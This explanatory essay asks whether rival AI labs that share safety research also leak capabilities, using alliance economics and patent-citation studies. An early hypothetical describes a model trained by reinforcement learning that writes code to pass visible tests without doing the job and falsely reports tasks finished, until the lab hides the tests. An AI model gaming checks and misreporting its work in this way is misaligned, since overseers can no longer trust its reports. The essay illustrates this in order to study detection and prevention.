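# Does sharing AI safety research between rival labs also spread capabilities?

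## What could leak when rival AI labs share safety research?

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do safety research while also working to make their models more powerful. These labs compete hard, but they have reasons to share what they learn about danger, since a fault found by one lab may go unnoticed in another's models. However, safety work overlaps with work on capabilities, often involving the same staff and code, so a lab that explains a safety finding to a competitor may also help it build a more powerful system. People disagree about how often that would happen and how much it would matter.

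A fix for a safety problem can also make a model more capable, as in this hypothetical case. A lab trains a model to write software by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The lab finds that one version of this method makes its models deceive the grader. They write code that passes the tests without doing the job, then report the job as finished. An engineer notices because the grader's scores keep rising while human reviewers, who check a sample of the same work, see no improvement. The team traces the problem to a step in which the model can see some of the tests, so they hide the tests and add a second grader that reads the code. The repaired method makes the models more honest. It also makes them better programmers, because they can now earn a high score only by solving the problem.

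The lab must then decide what to tell a competitor that probably trains its models in a similar way. It could warn only that this type of training can produce cheating, and leave the competitor's engineers to find the cause. It could add how it detected the cheating, by comparing automatic scores with human ones, which is of little use for anything else. It could explain the fix, which is what the competitor wants most and also the part that improves programming. Or it could support the whole account with transcripts of the model at work, the curve of scores over the training run, and the length of the run. An experienced engineer could infer a good deal from those records about how the lab trains its models and how good they are.

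Labs have fairly strong reasons to share some safety research with competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure can push labs to sacrifice safety to keep pace, and that sharing methods would spread the effective ones faster, avoid duplicated work and raise the minimum standard across the industry. If labs also reported their accidents and near-misses to each other, one lab's failure could spare the others the same mistake. A lab has to weigh these gains against what it gives away, which is harder to determine, partly because people use the same few words for different things.

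### The vocabulary

A capability is something an AI model can do or, by extension, the knowledge needed to make a model do more. In the example, programming skill is a capability, and so is knowing how to build a grader that produces it.

An alliance is an agreement between independent organisations to share knowledge or do research together while still competing elsewhere. It can be anything from a standing body with written rules to two labs that swap incident reports. Rivals inside the alliance are partners, and other rivals are outsiders.

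The three best-known labs are starting to form something like an alliance. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The other two labs had not yet commented. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that all three planned a joint standards body and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

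The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That complaint is about who writes the rules and who gets to take part. An outsider could also complain that too little would leak, because the partners would learn from each other while everyone else learned nothing.

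Capability spillover is capability knowledge that reaches a rival as a side effect of sharing something else. If two labs agree to exchange only incident reports and one of them learns a better way to train models in the process, that is spillover, even if nobody broke a rule. It would not be spillover if the labs had agreed to build a commercial model together, because learning each other's training methods would be part of the agreement. Identifying spillover therefore requires knowing the alliance scope, meaning the subjects and activities that the agreement covers.

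A related term is capability externality, which means a gain in model performance that a piece of safety research produces, whoever receives it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred sort of answer more likely. The method can make a model both better behaved and more useful. In the invented case, the repaired grader has a capability externality as soon as it works, even if the lab has told no one about it. Spillover begins only when a rival gets hold of the repair. Spillover can also happen without a capability externality, because the lab's transcripts improve no model by themselves, but a rival may learn from them how the lab trains.

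### A technique, a fact about a model, or news

The most obvious thing that could leak is a technique that improves models. Any lab with the staff and computing power to apply it can use it, and the lab that shared it cannot take it back. Its value to the recipient depends heavily on how much detail is shared, since a one-sentence description may leave months of work to do. A technique can also help a rival without raising its model's test scores. Bucknall and colleagues point out that rivals may repurpose a safety advance to make a system more suitable for release. A lab can sell a model that was too unreliable once its behaviour is fixed, even if the fix adds no new knowledge.

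Facts about how a lab builds its model, or how well the model performs, can help a rival decide where to spend its computing budget, when to release and which customers to pursue. They probably lose value faster than techniques do, because a weakness in this year's model may be gone from the next one. They are also easy to give away by accident. Bucknall and colleagues describe inspectors who enter a data centre to certify how much computing power it holds, and who could learn about its hardware and security systems during the visit.

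The same work suggests a partial protection: limiting an exchange to checking claims that the parties already know. For example, asking a lab to confirm that it trained its model on a particular dataset calls for only a yes or no, whereas asking what data it used is open-ended. The narrower request reveals less, but it also turns up fewer of the surprises that safety researchers are often looking for.

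Sharing research can also reveal that something is possible without revealing the method. Suppose the lab mentions only that its repaired models now finish programming tasks they used to fail. A rival that had given up on this style of training has a reason to return to it and can stop spending money on alternatives. Safety testing routinely produces such news, because tests for dangerous abilities show what a model can do, and those abilities may have commercial uses. Even the lab's minimal warning about cheating has some value beyond safety, since it may save a competitor the cost of a failed training run. News like this is also hard to contain because anyone can repeat it in a sentence.

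### Who receives the leak

Sorting leaks by recipient and content makes the evidence easier to judge. The content is either general know-how, which any lab could use, or secrets about one lab's model. Techniques count as general know-how, as does most news about what is possible. The table illustrates the four combinations with examples from the case of the deceived grader.

| | Leak to a partner | Leak to an outsider |
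|---|---|---|
| **General know-how** | The partner adopts the repaired grader to stop cheating, and its models become better programmers. | A lab outside the alliance learns of the repair from a joint paper or from someone it hires away from a partner. |
| **Model-specific secrets** | The partner works out from the transcripts how long the lab trains its model and which tasks still defeat it. | The transcripts, or a summary of them, reach a lab that never signed the agreement. |

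Different people will worry about different leaks. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the risk that cooperation advances AI capabilities everywhere from the risk that it advances one rival relative to the leader. If the repaired grader reaches every lab, the whole field moves faster, though the labs' ranking may not change. The lab's investors might accept that, but anyone who wants safety work to have time to catch up is worse off. If the transcripts reach only one partner that is behind, the best model in the world doesn't improve, and the lab that shared them bears most of the loss.

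Their analysis concerns rival states, chiefly the United States and China, and only partly applies to companies. Governments worry that cooperation will expose secrets about weapons or national infrastructure, or let a rival plant hidden flaws in a shared system. Those fears seem less pressing between two companies in the same country. But such companies can hire each other's staff far more easily than rival governments can, and no agreement on research will stop knowledge from spreading that way. The distinction between a general advance and a relative one still applies reasonably well to companies.

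Leaks to partners and leaks to outsiders also require different evidence. With a partner, an investigator knows who received the knowledge and when the exchange began. The natural test is to compare what the partner could do before and after the exchange, and to compare its progress with that of similar labs outside the alliance. But labs that choose each other as partners may already be alike, and might have converged without any agreement. The investigator also has to separate what the partners meant to share from what came with it, which requires a clear record of the alliance's scope and probably some candour from the people who attended the meetings.

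Outsiders take part in no agreed exchange that an investigator could examine, so the investigator has to look for other signs that knowledge has reached them. In other industries, economists have used patent citations, the references that one patent makes to earlier patents. The alliance's effect is also harder to isolate for outsiders, because they learn from published papers, from new staff and from using rivals' products whether or not an alliance exists. An alliance could even reduce what outsiders learn, because partners that share a finding among themselves may no longer publish it. We can therefore conclude little about outsiders from evidence that partners learn a great deal from each other.

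Leaks of model-specific secrets are hard to trace. A company that has learned a rival's secret gains nothing by announcing it, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

### Three answers

One view is that sharing safety research spreads almost no capabilities, because safety findings mostly concern faults, tests and precautions, which a lab can describe without explaining what makes its models powerful. Felstead comes close to this view and expects that labs could take a joint approach to safety and still compete on their individual strengths.

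Others think sharing safety research can also spread capabilities. A model that reliably does what its users ask is often both safer and more valuable, so much of what a lab knows about safety also helps it build a better product. A lab that has fallen behind would then have a motive to join a safety alliance to learn how to improve its own models.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the risk of leaks depends on the area of research. Of the four areas they examined, they judged two easier for rivals to collaborate on. These were verification (methods for checking claims about AI systems) and writing shared protocols, which mostly records what every party already knows. They thought shared infrastructure and joint evaluations were harder, because software made for safety research may also speed up other research, and testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon can involve sensitive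 information.

What could leak depends on how labs share research as well as on its subject. Felstead's catalogue of ways for labs to collaborate ranges from disclosing incidents, through exchanging alignment methods (techniques for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), to pooling computing power and jointly building models for safety tests. An incident report can contain just a warning, but engineers who build a model together will see each other's tools and working habits, and much of what they learn won't be listed in any agreement. Closer contact also has safety benefits, which is why Felstead counts it as a possible shortcoming that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly available ones. That restriction also limited what either company could learn about the other's unreleased work.

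## How does an alliance pass knowledge to partners and hold it back from outsiders?

The knowledge an alliance leaks depends on the ties between its members as well as on what they agree to share. *Knowledge Networks as Channels and Conduits* (Owen-Smith and Powell, 2004) describes two kinds of tie. An open channel, which the paper compares to a sprinkler, carries knowledge between organisations but also lets some of it escape to others. A closed conduit confines knowledge to the parties through legal terms such as non-disclosure agreements and exclusive licences.

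Whether the ties between organisations are sealed or leaky affects who gains knowledge. Only the parties to a sealed tie learn from it, so organisations with the most ties learn most. If ties leak, a loose connection to the surrounding community may be enough, though an organisation with no links to that community still hears little. A rival outside a leaky alliance can therefore learn from it, for example through a university that works with one of the partners.

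### Closeness and openness

A hypothetical example in AI involves two frontier labs, Alder and Birch, with offices in the same city. Many of their staff studied together and still meet socially. Alder, which stopped its model deceiving an automatic grader in the earlier example, has agreed to exchange safety findings with Birch. A third lab, Cedar, competes with both and is not part of the agreement.

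Owen-Smith and Powell argue that knowledge shared through an alliance reaches outsiders more easily when the partners are close together. Engineers from different companies in one region share informal circles and a job market, so what two companies tell each other under contract soon mixes with what their employees tell friends. A formal tie also gives a company access to this informal network by making it known to local scientists and more visible to job seekers. Over long distances these informal routes are weaker, and more of the knowledge moves under contract.

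The other condition is whether the dominant members of a network believe in open disclosure. Universities and public research institutes generally publish what they find and do little to control who learns of it. If most of the important ties run through them, knowledge will spread even when some companies would prefer secrecy. Legal terms keep knowledge between partners only if the people on both sides enforce them. Owen-Smith and Powell tested both ideas on biotechnology firms in Boston and found support for each.

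Closeness would make the tie between Alder and Birch open. Their attitude to disclosure is harder to judge. Both companies have secrets to protect, which favours a closed conduit, but their safety researchers may behave more like academics. A warning about a dangerous training method does the most good if every lab hears it, so these researchers may want Cedar to know. A safety alliance could therefore leak more than the same two companies' commercial dealings, partly on purpose.

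The comparison with biotechnology has limits. A biotechnology firm can patent a drug and still own it after everyone has heard how it works. An AI lab that relies on keeping its training methods secret loses that protection once others learn them, so an open channel would probably do it more harm.

Closure also has a drawback. Owen-Smith and Powell suggest that closed conduits are reliable but rigid and suit a field that changes slowly, while open channels suit one that is hard to predict. AI is changing fast, so labs that sealed every tie might miss much that they would want to know.

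### Knowledge that people can't write down

Partners can have an open tie and still pass no useful knowledge through it. *Knowledge, Networks, and Knowledge Networks* (Phelps, Heidl and Wadhwa, 2012), a review of 167 empirical studies, defines knowledge transfer as a source's efforts to share knowledge and a receiver's efforts to acquire and absorb it. In an unintended leak, the source makes no effort to help, so the receiver has to do more of the work.

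Some kinds of knowledge take more work to pass to a partner than others. Alder can describe its repair to the grader in two sentences, but it would struggle to write down how its engineers knew that the scores were rising too smoothly, or how long they wait before abandoning a bad training run. The engineers' know-how is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put in writing and which people learn mainly by working with those who have it.

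Tacit knowledge gives some protection against outsiders. If Cedar obtains the two-sentence description, it still has to discover the rest by trial and error. But this knowledge is hard to keep from partners who work together. Birch's engineers would pick it up by sitting next to Alder's for a few months, even if nobody decided to tell them. So an alliance that moves from swapping documents to joint projects probably gives its partners a growing advantage over outsiders, at least until someone with the know-how takes a job elsewhere.

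*Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) describes a case from earlier research in which Nypro, a plastics moulder, worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. The project needed a lot of joint problem-solving, but Nypro's senior managers resisted closer integration of the two engineering teams. Much of Nypro's technology consisted of unpatented process improvements that it kept as trade secrets. The managers feared that Vistakon could use those secrets to develop a different way of making lenses or to bargain down Nypro's prices. They also feared that Vistakon engineers who learned the secrets would go to work for Nypro's direct competitors.

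Researchers have tested the theory of tacit knowledge less than its popularity might suggest. Of the studies Phelps and colleagues reviewed, only about an eighth looked at properties of the knowledge itself, such as how tacit or complex it was. Most examined the shape of the network or the relationships within it.

### Why rivals are the best listeners

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that it depends largely on what the organisation already knows about the subject. In one experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal, partly because they understood the underlying concepts. In a company, people also need enough shared vocabulary to pass the knowledge on, and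 must know which colleague could use it.

In words, their model of what a company knows looks like this:

*New technical knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × (knowledge leaking from rivals + knowledge from outside the industry)*

Because absorptive capacity multiplies the knowledge that leaks, a company with none gains nothing from a leak, however large. Companies build this capacity mainly by doing research themselves, so a research budget pays for both discoveries and the ability to understand other people's. Cohen and Levinthal use this to explain why companies fund basic research that everyone can read. It helps them become a "fast second" when a competitor makes a major advance.

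To test the theory, they combined a survey of research managers with spending figures for 1,719 business units in American manufacturing. The data couldn't show what companies learned, but spending mostly followed the pattern expected if companies needed to do research in order to learn. In chemicals and electrical equipment, for example, research spending was higher where more knowledge leaked to competitors. That makes sense if companies must do research to profit from each other's leaks, but would be odd if leaks only discouraged research. This evidence is indirect, and the spending figures date from the 1970s.

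The companies with the most relevant prior knowledge are usually direct rivals. If an Alder engineer mentioned at a party that hiding the tests made the model better at programming, a hospital administrator who uses AI at work would learn nothing. A Birch engineer who has fought the same problem would see at once why the remark matters and know which colleague to tell. Birch also has the code and computing power to try it that week. Alder's managers would therefore least want the remark to reach the listener best able to use it. Cedar's engineers would understand it equally well, so alliance membership makes no difference to this part of the mechanism.

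Similarity helps partners learn from each other only up to a point. Cohen and Levinthal argue that learning needs some difference in knowledge as well as some overlap. If Alder and Birch already train their models in the same way, their staff can talk at length and give away little of value. A leak is harmful when it supplies the one piece a competitor is missing, because a nearly identical competitor can use it immediately.

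Much weaker labs would gain less. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new findings there, because they build on earlier findings the company missed. They also note that joint research ventures are more common in mature technologies, and suggest this is partly because members of a venture in a fast-moving field must pay for a lot of internal research before they can use the results. Frontier labs have already paid for most of that research. If the theory applies to them, accidental leaks from a safety alliance would mostly narrow the gaps among the leading labs and do much less to help a newcomer join them.

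### Common benefits, private benefits and the race to learn

A partner may also set out to learn, rather than just listen. *The dynamics of learning alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) explains when it would want to by separating common benefits from private ones. Common benefits come from the partners' collective use of what they learn, in the areas the alliance covers. Private benefits go to one partner alone, when it picks up skills from the other and applies them elsewhere in its business. Alder and Birch would gain a common benefit if both used what they learn about cheating to make their models more honest. Birch would gain a private benefit if it used the repaired grader to sell a better programming assistant.

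According to Khanna and colleagues, competition inside an alliance is most severe when a company's private benefits are large compared with the common ones. Opportunities outside the alliance therefore affect how companies behave within it. They measure this with "relative scope", which compares the activities the alliance covers with everything the company does.

The relative scope of a safety alliance is small, because nearly all of a lab's income comes from activities outside it. Restricting the alliance to a few safety topics as a precaution gives each partner less to see, but it also leaves more of each partner's business outside the alliance, where it can earn private benefits from what it does see. Which effect is larger will depend on how closely the chosen topics resemble the labs' commercial work. *The Scope of Alliances* (Khanna, 1998) ranks the choice of scope among the most important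 tasks for alliance managers.

High private benefits can start a learning race. A partner can usually collect its private benefits as soon as it has learned enough, whereas common benefits tend to require both sides to keep working. Once a partner has learned enough, staying in the alliance mainly takes up its staff time and exposes more of its secrets, so it has reason to leave unless the remaining common benefits are large. The other partner can foresee this, so it tries to learn faster and reveal less. *Knowledge Spillover and the Learning of Knowledge Protection in Alliances* (Rademaker, Friedmann and Lavie, 2022) describes a similar dynamic, in which each side absorbs what it can while shielding its own knowledge.

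Exploiting a partner can leave everyone in an alliance worse off. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (Larsson and colleagues, 1998) argues that being a good partner invites exploitation, which undermines the learning that made the alliance worthwhile. Kapmeier's *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* uses a computer simulation to trace how this happens. When one company's scientists have learned enough for their private purposes, they become less open. Their counterparts notice and do the same, and then managers lose trust and withdraw staff. The simulation assumes these reactions, so it can show how an alliance would collapse but not how often this happens.

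An obvious objection is that the likely loser of a race would never enter it. Arora and colleagues build this into a model in which companies first decide whether to share knowledge, then bargain over the value it creates. The companies can't commit in advance to finishing the project together.

For example, suppose that sharing knowledge costs Alder and Birch 3 each, and that the finished project is worth 10. If neither lab could profit alone from what it learned, they would split the 10 equally and each come out 2 ahead. Now suppose Birch could leave and earn 6 by itself, while Alder could earn nothing alone. Birch will insist on at least 6. If they split the other 4 equally, Birch gets 8 and Alder gets 2, which is less than Alder's cost of sharing. Alder therefore refuses to share, and the labs lose a combined gain of 4, even though Birch might never have left.

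In this model, the stronger learner sometimes does best by restricting its own learning. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Intel, Toyota and Cisco seem to have done so through internal barriers between teams, and why Toyota was willing to teach its manufacturing methods to General Motors, a competitor. They also cite research suggesting that few companies enter alliances intending to race. *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (Inkpen, 2000) argues more broadly that the simple economic models behind Khanna and colleagues' framework leave it somewhat disconnected from how people manage alliances. Some alliances probably tempt partners into a learning race, but we shouldn't assume that most partners give in.

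AI labs differ from these models because a lab can use shared knowledge to harm a direct competitor without leaving the alliance. Birch could put the repaired grader into its commercial training and still attend every safety meeting, and its better programming assistant would take customers from Alder. Arora and colleagues focus on benefits that a partner can collect only by leaving. They argue that knowledge a company can use without endangering the alliance makes the alliance more attractive to that company and does its partner no harm, which seems wrong for direct competitors. So Alder should worry more about a partner that quietly uses what it learns and stays than about one that leaves, because no departure would alert it.

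The common benefits of safety may also do less to keep labs in the alliance than they seem to. If the alliance publishes its warnings, a lab that leaves can still read them. Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010) point out that when benefits are available to all partners, each is tempted to let the others do the work. But a lab that fears a serious accident will highly value preventing one anywhere, so it has less reason to risk the exchange for a commercial advantage.

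### What closes a conduit

Closing a tie can mean stopping a partner from repeating what it learns, which protects against outsiders, or stopping it from using that knowledge for other purposes, which protects against the partner itself.

Alder and Birch could start with a non-disclosure agreement, which can forbid each lab to repeat what it learns from the other and restrict how it uses that knowledge. Such an agreement works fairly well for clearly defined material, such as transcripts of Alder's model at work, but less well for ideas. Arora and colleagues note that companies often can't foresee what new knowledge an alliance will create, or separate it from what the partners already knew. If Birch starts hiding tests from its models, it can claim, perhaps truthfully, that its engineers had been planning to do so for months.

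Exclusivity, a promise not to run a similar exchange with anyone else, would also stop Alder's methods from reaching Cedar through a second agreement between Birch and Cedar. But a safety alliance has good reason not to require it, because the alliance's purpose is to spread warnings, and a lab that had promised exclusivity couldn't pass them on. Alder and Birch could apply exclusivity only to the details of a repair and remain free to share the warning, if they can separate the two.

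Shared ownership gives partners a stake in each other's success and usually brings joint management, which makes it easier to control where technology goes. A termination fee has a similar effect because it makes leaving expensive. Alder and Birch own no part of each other, so Birch keeps the whole gain if it takes a customer from Alder. They could agree on a fee, but it would penalise only a partner that left. Arora and colleagues conclude that contracts and equity stakes fully solve the bargaining problem only under strict conditions, so they emphasise the limits that companies place on themselves.

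One such limit is an internal wall. Birch could bar the people who attend the exchange from discussing it with those who train its commercial models. In Kapmeier's account of alliances, gatekeepers similarly restrict the flow of knowledge to other parts of the business. This would be easy for some safety findings, such as an incident report about misuse, which the training team doesn't need to see. But Alder's repair to the grader is a change to how models are trained, so Birch can't adopt it without telling the people the wall is meant to keep out.

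Companies can also protect themselves by sending less-informed staff. Members of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium of American computer and chip companies founded in 1983, were reluctant to send senior engineers because they feared leaks. Chief Executive's *Strategic Alliances* reports that the less experienced people they sent caused severe quality problems. Alder and Birch would face the same choice, and junior staff might well miss the subtle faults that a safety exchange is meant to find.

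The remaining deterrent is the fear of losing future cooperation. If a lab exploits its partner, others may refuse to share with it again, and Kapmeier argues that chasing short-term private gains can ruin a company's reputation across its industry. It helps if the labs' employees live in the same city, because friends who share secrets also tell each other who broke a promise. But exploitation damages a lab's reputation only if people can detect it, and Alder can't easily tell whether Birch's better programming assistant came from the exchange or from Birch's own research. The threat is also weaker if either lab expects the next year or two to decide the competition, because cooperation after that would be worth little to it.

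## Do alliance partners learn more than they agreed to share?

Economists who study alliances rarely see what one company's engineers tell another's, so most of them use patent citations to detect leaks between partners. A company that cites its partner's patents more often after an alliance begins has probably learned something from that partner.

Studies that use this method suggest that partners learn things outside the agreed subject, though much less than they learn inside it. The form of the alliance may affect how much extra they learn, but findings conflict on which form limits this best. The companies studied also patent much of what they invent, whereas AI labs keep most of their important methods secret.

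### How patent citations trace knowledge

Suppose that Alder and Birch did patent their inventions. An investigator could count the references in Birch's patents for several years before the alliance began and for several years after.

| | Before the alliance | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| All references in Birch's patents | 500 | 1,000 |
| References to Alder's patents | 5 | 30 |
| Cross-citation rate | 1% | 3% |

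The cross-citation rate is the share of a company's references that go to its partner:

*Cross-citation rate = citations to Alder's patents in Birch's patents ÷ all citations in Birch's patents*

The share of Birch's citations that go to Alder is more informative here than the number, because Birch now files more patents and would cite everyone more often. That share has risen by two percentage points. Some of the rise might have happened without the alliance, for example if the whole industry had taken up methods that Alder invented. If similar companies with no alliance increased the share of their citations that go to each other by half a point over the same years, the alliance's apparent effect is one and a half points.

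Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996) introduced this measure in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*. They applied it to 792 two-company alliances that began in 1985 or 1986 and included at least one American company. For the period before the alliances, they used patents applied for from 1979 and granted by the end of 1984. For the period after, they used patents applied for from 1987 and granted by late 1994. They compared the allied pairs with 858 pairs drawn at random from the same set of companies, with no recorded alliance between the two companies in each pair.

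### Partners that converge and partners that specialise

Allied companies did not, on average, grow more alike. Mowery and colleagues added both partners' cross-citation rates together and found that the total rose by only 0.06 percentage points more among allies than among unallied pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they measured only the size of the change, whether up or down, the allies' combined rate had changed by 0.62 points more. That is a large difference, since this rate averaged only 0.57% before the alliance.

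Their explanation is that some partners acquire each other's skills while others only use them. If one company designs an advanced chip and the other manufactures it, each can concentrate on what it does best, and their expertise becomes less alike. A safety alliance could work the same way if Birch sent its models to Alder for testing and never learned how to build the tests. The result is less secure than it looks, however, because citation rates can't fall much between companies that hardly cite each other. Allies may show bigger swings partly because they cited each other more to begin with.

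Among the study's 191 alliances in which cross-citation rose, partners that shared ownership of a venture learned more from each other than partners with only a contract. A company's rate of citing its partner rose by about 1.1 points more under shared ownership, compared with an average rise of 1.0 for the whole group. Partners also learned less under one-way contracts, such as paid technology licences, than under two-way contracts, such as joint development.

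Mowery and colleagues report that the benefit of shared ownership appeared across all 792 alliances as well as in the subset where learning seemed to occur. Looking only at that subset could have exaggerated the benefit. But when they accounted for each company's size and research spending, which left only 155 observations, the estimated benefit fell to 0.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this partly to the smaller sample.

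Prior knowledge was a more reliable predictor. If a company's rate of citing its partner was one point higher before the alliance, that rate later rose by about 0.7 points more, as the theory of absorptive capacity suggests. High research spending by itself made no detectable difference. What a frontier lab learns from a partner may therefore depend less on its large budget than on whether it has worked on the same problems.

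A later comparison found clearer signs that knowledge flows between allies. Gomes-Casseres, Hagedoorn and Jaffe found in 2006 that more knowledge flowed between allied companies than between unallied ones, but less than between units of a single company, according to Giura's *The Impact of Network Centrality on Related and Unrelated Knowledge Transfers* (2023). Flows were larger when the partners were similar in technology, location and line of business.

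The last of those similarities is the most worrying for AI labs, which are all in the same industry, but the evidence on it conflicts. In one of Mowery and colleagues' models, partners in the same industry converged less than other partners, and in another, being in the same industry made no difference. Direct competitors may have more to learn from each other but may also guard their knowledge more carefully.

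### Inside and outside the agreed subject

Cross-citation can rise because partners learned what they agreed to share or because they learned more than that. If Alder agrees to teach Birch about automatic graders and Birch then cites Alder's grader patents, the alliance has worked as intended. *Alliance Structure and the Scope of Knowledge Transfer* (Oxley and Wada, 2009) separated this intended learning from other learning, which makes it the closest existing test of a safety-only agreement.

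Oxley and Wada examined agreements from 1988 to 1991 between American and Japanese companies, using a private dataset built from filings that companies had to make with the Japanese government. As Giura explains, they defined each alliance's subject by the technology classes that patent offices had assigned to the licensed patents. If the company receiving a licence cited its partner more often in those classes, Oxley and Wada counted the increase as knowledge related to the alliance. They treated an increase in any other class as leakage.

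In the example, Birch cited Alder 25 more times after the alliance began. Suppose 20 of those extra citations are in the class for automatic graders, which the agreement covers. Those would be agreed learning. If the other 5 are in a class for cooling computer chips, which the agreement does not cover, they would be leakage.

Oxley and Wada compared two forms of alliance. In an equity joint venture, the partners set up a separate company and share its ownership. Under a "bare" licence, one company simply permits another to use its technology. Compared with bare licences, joint ventures had three effects:

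- More knowledge passed between the partners inside the agreed subject.
- The Japanese company built that knowledge into its own later inventions sooner.
- Significantly less knowledge leaked outside the agreed subject.

The third result is surprising because people in a joint venture work closely together, so we might expect them to learn more of what nobody meant to teach them as well as more of what was agreed. Oxley and Wada conclude that the venture's administrative structures limit this leakage. Frankort (2013), in a study of American information technology companies, describes these structures as a separate management board and stricter disclosure requirements, which let each owner watch what the other takes.

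<br>

This is encouraging for a safety alliance, because it suggests that partners can share a subject in depth without giving away everything else. But both groups in the comparison had an alliance. Joint ventures leaked less than licences, but they may still have leaked more than two companies with no agreement would.

The result also depends on the controls. If Alder and Birch only swap documents, their exchange looks more like a licence than a joint venture, so they shouldn't expect a joint venture's protection. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly plan could come closer to a joint venture if it had its own managers and staff, with rules about what they may take back to their employers.

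A more serious difficulty is that Oxley and Wada drew the boundary around a technology, whereas a safety-only agreement draws it around a purpose. If the agreement covers cheating during training, Alder's repaired grader is plainly included despite its commercial value, and Oxley and Wada's method would count its transfer as a success. Their other two results then become a warning, because a joint venture would pass on more about the repair and help Birch use it sooner. The study supports the idea that an alliance can keep graders separate from chip cooling, but it gives no reason to think that an alliance can share a safety technique while holding back its commercial value.

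### Later tests

Giura applied the same division between agreed and unagreed learning to 613 research alliances, each between two American companies, that began between 1990 and 1996. She compared the partners' patent citations to each other in the ten years before each alliance and the ten years after. On average, the two partners together gained about 101 citations inside the alliance's subject and 15 outside it, so roughly one in eight of the new citations was outside the agreed subject. A few very large alliances dominate these averages. The study also had no comparison group of unallied companies, so some of the increase probably reflects general growth in patenting.

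When partners learned more about the alliance's subject, they also tended to learn more outside it. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this is because large companies with many patents will have more citations of both kinds. Even so, it should make us doubt that labs can share a lot about safety without leaking anything else.

Giura did not reproduce Oxley and Wada's result for joint ventures. In her main analysis, learning did not differ reliably between joint ventures and contracts, either within the alliance's subject or outside it. When she analysed the partners separately, joint ventures were associated with roughly four times as much learning outside the subject, after accounting for other factors. That estimate is fragile, since only about 39 of the 613 alliances were joint ventures. She also compared joint ventures with research contracts, under which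 engineers may work together quite closely, rather than with bare licences. And she defined each alliance's subject by its industry code, which is a cruder boundary than a list of licensed patents. Her study weakens the case for joint ventures as a safeguard but does not overturn it.

She found that when a company had many alliances, there was more learning inside the agreed subject and less outside it. She attributes this to reputation, since a well-connected company can warn many others about a partner that takes too much. The finding gives some support to the idea that fear of losing future cooperation restrains partners, although well-connected companies may differ in other ways too.

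In *Open Innovation Norms and Knowledge Transfer in Interfirm Technology Alliances*, Frankort (2013) found that the advantage of joint ventures over contracts in passing on knowledge shrank as alliances became more common in the industry. The study followed pairs of allied companies in American information technology from 1980 to 1999, with 1,888 yearly observations. Frankort attributes the change to a growing norm of collaboration, which gave companies more to lose by behaving badly. The change was concentrated in software and microelectronics, and in alliances between two companies rather than several. Software is the closest of these industries to AI, so two labs might now learn nearly as much under a contract as in a joint venture. However, Frankort measured total learning, so we can't tell whether contracts also became better at preventing leaks.

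Companies may also get better at protecting their knowledge with practice. Rademaker and colleagues studied 529 alliances of East Asian companies between 1999 and 2015. Companies that had become more skilled at getting past their partners' defences were better at guarding their own knowledge in later alliances, though the benefit shrank with each further gain in skill. The effect was stronger when the earlier partner came from a country with better legal protection for inventions. If AI labs learn in the same way, they will probably leak the most knowledge in their first safety alliance.

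*Knowledge Transfers in Alliances*, by Ravichandran and Giura (2019), reports that more knowledge reached a company when it and its partner both used information technology intensively, as every AI lab does. *Strategic alliances and knowledge* (2014) reports that learning first rises with the length of an alliance and then falls.

Partners can run out of things to teach each other. *R&D Partnership Portfolios and the Inflow of Technological Knowledge* (Frankort, Hagedoorn and Letterie, 2012) gives the example of IBM, which by the 1990s seemed to have learned all it could from long-standing partners such as Apple, Siemens and Toshiba, and turned to new ones. AI labs might take longer to reach that point because they keep developing new methods.

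### Partners that learned more than they taught

The best-known accounts of one-sided learning come from interviews. In Hamel's 1991 study of international alliances, which Mowery and colleagues quote, an American executive described a 20-year alliance between their industrial products company and a Japanese firm. "They learned the business from us, mastered our process technology", the executive said, adding that the Japanese firm was now a competitor outside Japan. In related work, Hamel and two colleagues described several alliances from which the Japanese partner emerged stronger, and attributed this to its greater effort to learn.

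Such cases show that a partner can learn enough to become a serious rival, which average citation rates might hide, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. A company that has lost ground has a reason to blame its partner, and a researcher interested in one-sided learning will naturally pick striking examples. Hamel also applied the argument to whole nations, suggesting that British companies shared the Americans' arrogance while the French were nearly as good at learning as the Japanese. Mowery and colleagues call these very broad generalisations from minimal evidence. In their own data, Japanese companies learned no more from American partners than other foreign companies did, and possibly less.

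Hamel's distinction between using a partner's skill and acquiring it has held up better. Mowery and colleagues use it to explain why some partners' skills become less alike. Alder's managers could use it to ask whether the alliance gives Birch the results of Alder's work or teaches Birch to do that work.

### How competitors limit what they share

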